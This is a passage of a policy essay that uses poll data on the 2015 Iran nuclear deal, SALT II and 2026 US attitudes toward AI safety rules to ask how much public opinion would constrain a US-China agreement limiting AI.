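Approval in Pew's surveys fell by 12 points in the six weeks before Congress voted, far more than the margin of error for the change, which was about 4.5 points (√(3.6² + 2.7²)). Disapproval hardly rose, and most of the loss showed up as "no opinion." Support fell mainly because lukewarm supporters stopped approving, without opponents having to convert many of them.

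The size of the fall is uncertain because the September sample may have been less interested in politics. The share of people who had heard nothing at all about the deal rose from 21% to 30%, despite weeks of public argument about it. A difference in samples can't explain the whole fall, however, because approval also dropped from 38% to 27% among people who had heard of the deal.

Opinion changed little among people who followed the argument closely. Among Democrats who had heard a lot about the deal, 74% approved in July and 76% in September. Among Republicans who had heard a lot, disapproval rose from 84% to 90%. These groups are small, with only about 100 Democrats in the September survey, but the results fit the theory that cues from political elites harden opinion among attentive partisans and leave other people's opinions unsettled.

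### How did the deal survive, and why did it end?

A law passed that May gave Congress 60 days to review the deal, according to *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal* (Davenport, 2015). On September 10, three days after Pew finished its interviews, a Senate motion to move ahead with a resolution of disapproval won 58 votes to 42 but failed because it needed 60. The Hill's *Dems filibuster Iran vote* reports that some opponents of the deal had expected to reach 67, enough to override a presidential veto. The 42 senators who voted against the motion were one more than the 41 needed to block the resolution, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate Democrats keep Iran nuclear deal alive* (2015).

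Voting rules mattered more than polls when the Senate considered the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Obama had not submitted the deal as a treaty, so its supporters needed only 41 senators to block a resolution against it, and they had 42. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. With all 100 voting, that would have been 67, or 25 more than the deal's supporters had.

Democratic voters' opinions may still have influenced the Senate vote. Only 21% of Americans approved of the deal, but Democratic voters approved by 42% to 29%, and those who had heard a lot about it approved by 76% to 16%. A Democratic senator worried about a primary election had good reason to vote with the president. All but four Senate Democrats backed the deal despite expensive lobbying against it, according to The Forward's *Senate Democrats Block Last Gasp GOP Move on Iran*. But party loyalty would have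 led to the same vote, so the polls can't show how much these voters influenced it.

Pew Research Center's *Public Is Skeptical of the Iran Agreement* (2018) found that approval of the Iran nuclear deal had recovered to 32%, with 40% disapproving. Support was higher when people were asked about leaving the deal. In a CNN poll (2018) from the first days of May, 63% said the United States should not withdraw and 29% said it should. Since 62% believed Iran had violated the terms, at least 25% must have wanted to stay in a deal they thought Iran had already broken (63 + 62 − 100). Trump announced the withdrawal on May 8, the day CNN published the poll.

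Support for the deal was weaker than CNN's 63% suggested. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week, reported by The Wire, found 29% for ending the deal, the same as CNN's, but only 42% for remaining, with 28% who didn't know. Nearly all of CNN's extra support seems to have come from people who would have said "don't know" if the poll had made that easier. After the withdrawal, a HuffPost/YouGov poll found that only 41% of respondents had strong feelings about the deal, according to Iran Times.

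Even Trump's voters had not demanded a withdrawal. CNN found that 51% of Republicans favored it, and Reuters/Ipsos found 44%. Financial Tribune's *67% of Americans Want to Stay in Iran Deal* reports that Republicans had been evenly split the previous October. Trump suffered little political damage from ignoring a mostly indifferent majority. Joe Biden took office in 2021 wanting to restore the deal, but left without doing so.

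The deal took effect when about a fifth of the public approved of it and ended when most people, if pressed, wanted to keep it. An AI agreement that rested only on a president's signature could begin with similarly weak support, and another president could end it just as easily.

### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) in June 1979. The treaty needed far more votes than the Iran deal. It was also closer to a mutual limit on AI, because it set limits on both countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

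Polls on SALT II found a similar gap between support for the idea of an agreement and support for the actual treaty. In early 1979, roughly seven in 10 Americans told NBC News and the Associated Press that they favored an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons. When the Roper Organization asked about the treaty itself, well under half were in favor, and support weakened as the year went on. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll that January, only 23% could name the two countries in the talks.

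Carter needed 67 votes to ratify SALT II if every senator voted, and it was far from certain that he could get them. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion had nothing to do with the treaty's terms, but it made ratification impossible. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one.

The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments largely kept to its limits until Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The treaty restrained the two countries for longer than the United States stayed in the Iran deal. Neither government wanted to be the first to restart competition in the weapons it limited, and that probably did more to keep SALT II going than public support did. An AI limit would last longer if each government kept believing that it gained from the other's restraint.

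### AI rules and AI talks in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether polls predict policy. Few policies are as popular as AI safety rules. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey, 91% of adults said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. By early December, Congress had still not enacted binding safety requirements for developers of advanced AI.

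Many voters had noticed that the government was not doing what they wanted. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that neither the administration nor Congress took AI risks seriously, and wanted new regulations. In the *Trump and AI* poll of likely voters, 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. In the same poll, 76% put safety first and 55% thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 31% saw a difference between his priorities and their own (76 + 55 − 100).

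The same poll suggests why this did Trump so little political harm. Of those polled, 29% were unsure about his handling of AI, compared with 2% for his performance as president. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his performance but only 40% approved of his AI policy, so at least 37% supported him without endorsing that policy. Most of that group were probably unsure about it, since only 18% of Republicans disapproved. Slanted wording is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, because the two questions use almost the same words.

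Democrats thought the issue could hurt him. Hendrix cites a *Washington Post* report that they had "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack before the midterms. That makes AI a campaign issue, unlike most technology policy, but it doesn't show that AI changed many votes. Approval ratings also can't show how AI ranked against prices or health care when people voted.

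Republican opinion also made it somewhat easier for Trump not to pursue a slowdown. If he listened mainly to Republicans, he could conclude that they were worried about AI but did not want one. In three of four 2026 polls that Hendrix compares, a majority of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. The fourth, a CBS News/YouGov poll, asked what companies should do about it, and only 41% of Republicans wanted them to stop or slow down, compared with 68% of Democrats.

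Gallup found 80% support for AI safety rules in 2025, but that support had not produced federal legislation by the end of 2026. It may still do so, because Congress often takes years to act and officials who read such one-sided polls may eventually decide that doing nothing is dangerous.

The United States and China set up a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel, although no major pollster had asked Americans whether they wanted either. Polls showed general support for friendlier relations, but there is no sign that this support caused the talks. Trump and Xi both wanted a calmer relationship, neither needed legislative approval, and the measures cost American companies nothing.

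In 2026, a very popular policy stalled while one that pollsters had barely asked about went ahead. Trump's preferences would have predicted both outcomes better than any survey. So would the ease of each step, since binding rules need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they do show that a 30-point difference in support between two proposals is little help in predicting which will happen first.

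### Does opinion set only the outer limits?

The political scientist V. O. Key compared public opinion to a system of dikes, which limits the range of actions a government can take without determining which one it chooses. On this view, polls can show which actions would badly hurt leaders politically, but they can't predict what leaders will do.

The idea that leaders can choose any policy the public will tolerate fits most of this evidence. Obama and Trump could take opposite positions on Iran because the public would tolerate either. The idea is hard to test, however, because governments seldom propose things they expect voters to reject. Washington and Beijing have not proposed a joint AI laboratory, which could be because Americans would object or because neither government wants one.

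If Key was right, talks and warning channels are well within the limits that public opinion sets. They require little of voters, and even most China hawks wanted Trump to seek an economic deal with Xi. Common safety standards are probably within those limits too, at least if each country tests its own models and keeps the results. A standard that gave Chinese officials access to the inner workings of American models might fall outside them.

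Verified limits on AI development are politically borderline, and the Iran polls suggest that support for them would depend on how people heard about them. An announcement that stressed inspections and equal obligations might begin with majority support. If most people knew only that the president had made an AI deal with China, a third might approve. Opponents could easily attack mutual inspections, because an AI deal would probably open American facilities to inspectors as well as Chinese ones, whereas the Iran deal opened only Iranian facilities.

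Giving American AI research to Chinese companies is politically infeasible for now because so few people support it. A narrow exchange of safety findings might be feasible, particularly if the public saw it as protection against accidents.

These limits can change quickly. Support for friendly cooperation with China rose by 17 points in two years, and a crisis over Taiwan could reverse that in weeks, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did with support for SALT II. An agreement that took three years to negotiate would face a different public from the one polled at the start. The incident channel doesn't need a ratification vote, so a sudden shift in opinion would threaten it less than it would threaten a treaty.

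### How could opinion matter in China?

Chinese leaders have reasons to care what people think even though they do not have to win competitive elections. Anger at a foreign power can turn into criticism of a government that seems weak, and officials need the cooperation of companies and engineers to enforce a technical limit. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Beijing sometimes allows nationalist protests and sometimes stops them, partly to show foreign governments how much trouble a concession would cause at home. Chinese negotiators could likewise cite public hostility to American chip controls as a reason to refuse a cap on computing power or to ask for something in return.

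Chinese leaders may also find it harder than American leaders to know what the public thinks. Kertzer and colleagues mention the "dictator's dilemma," in which a ruler's power makes it hard to learn what citizens really want. If people exaggerate their patriotism in surveys and online, officials could overestimate the danger of compromising with Washington. But the government's influence over the news gives it a better chance than any American president has of preparing the public for a deal. So a Chinese majority against a limit on AI would probably be a weaker obstacle than an American one, as long as Xi himself wanted the limit.
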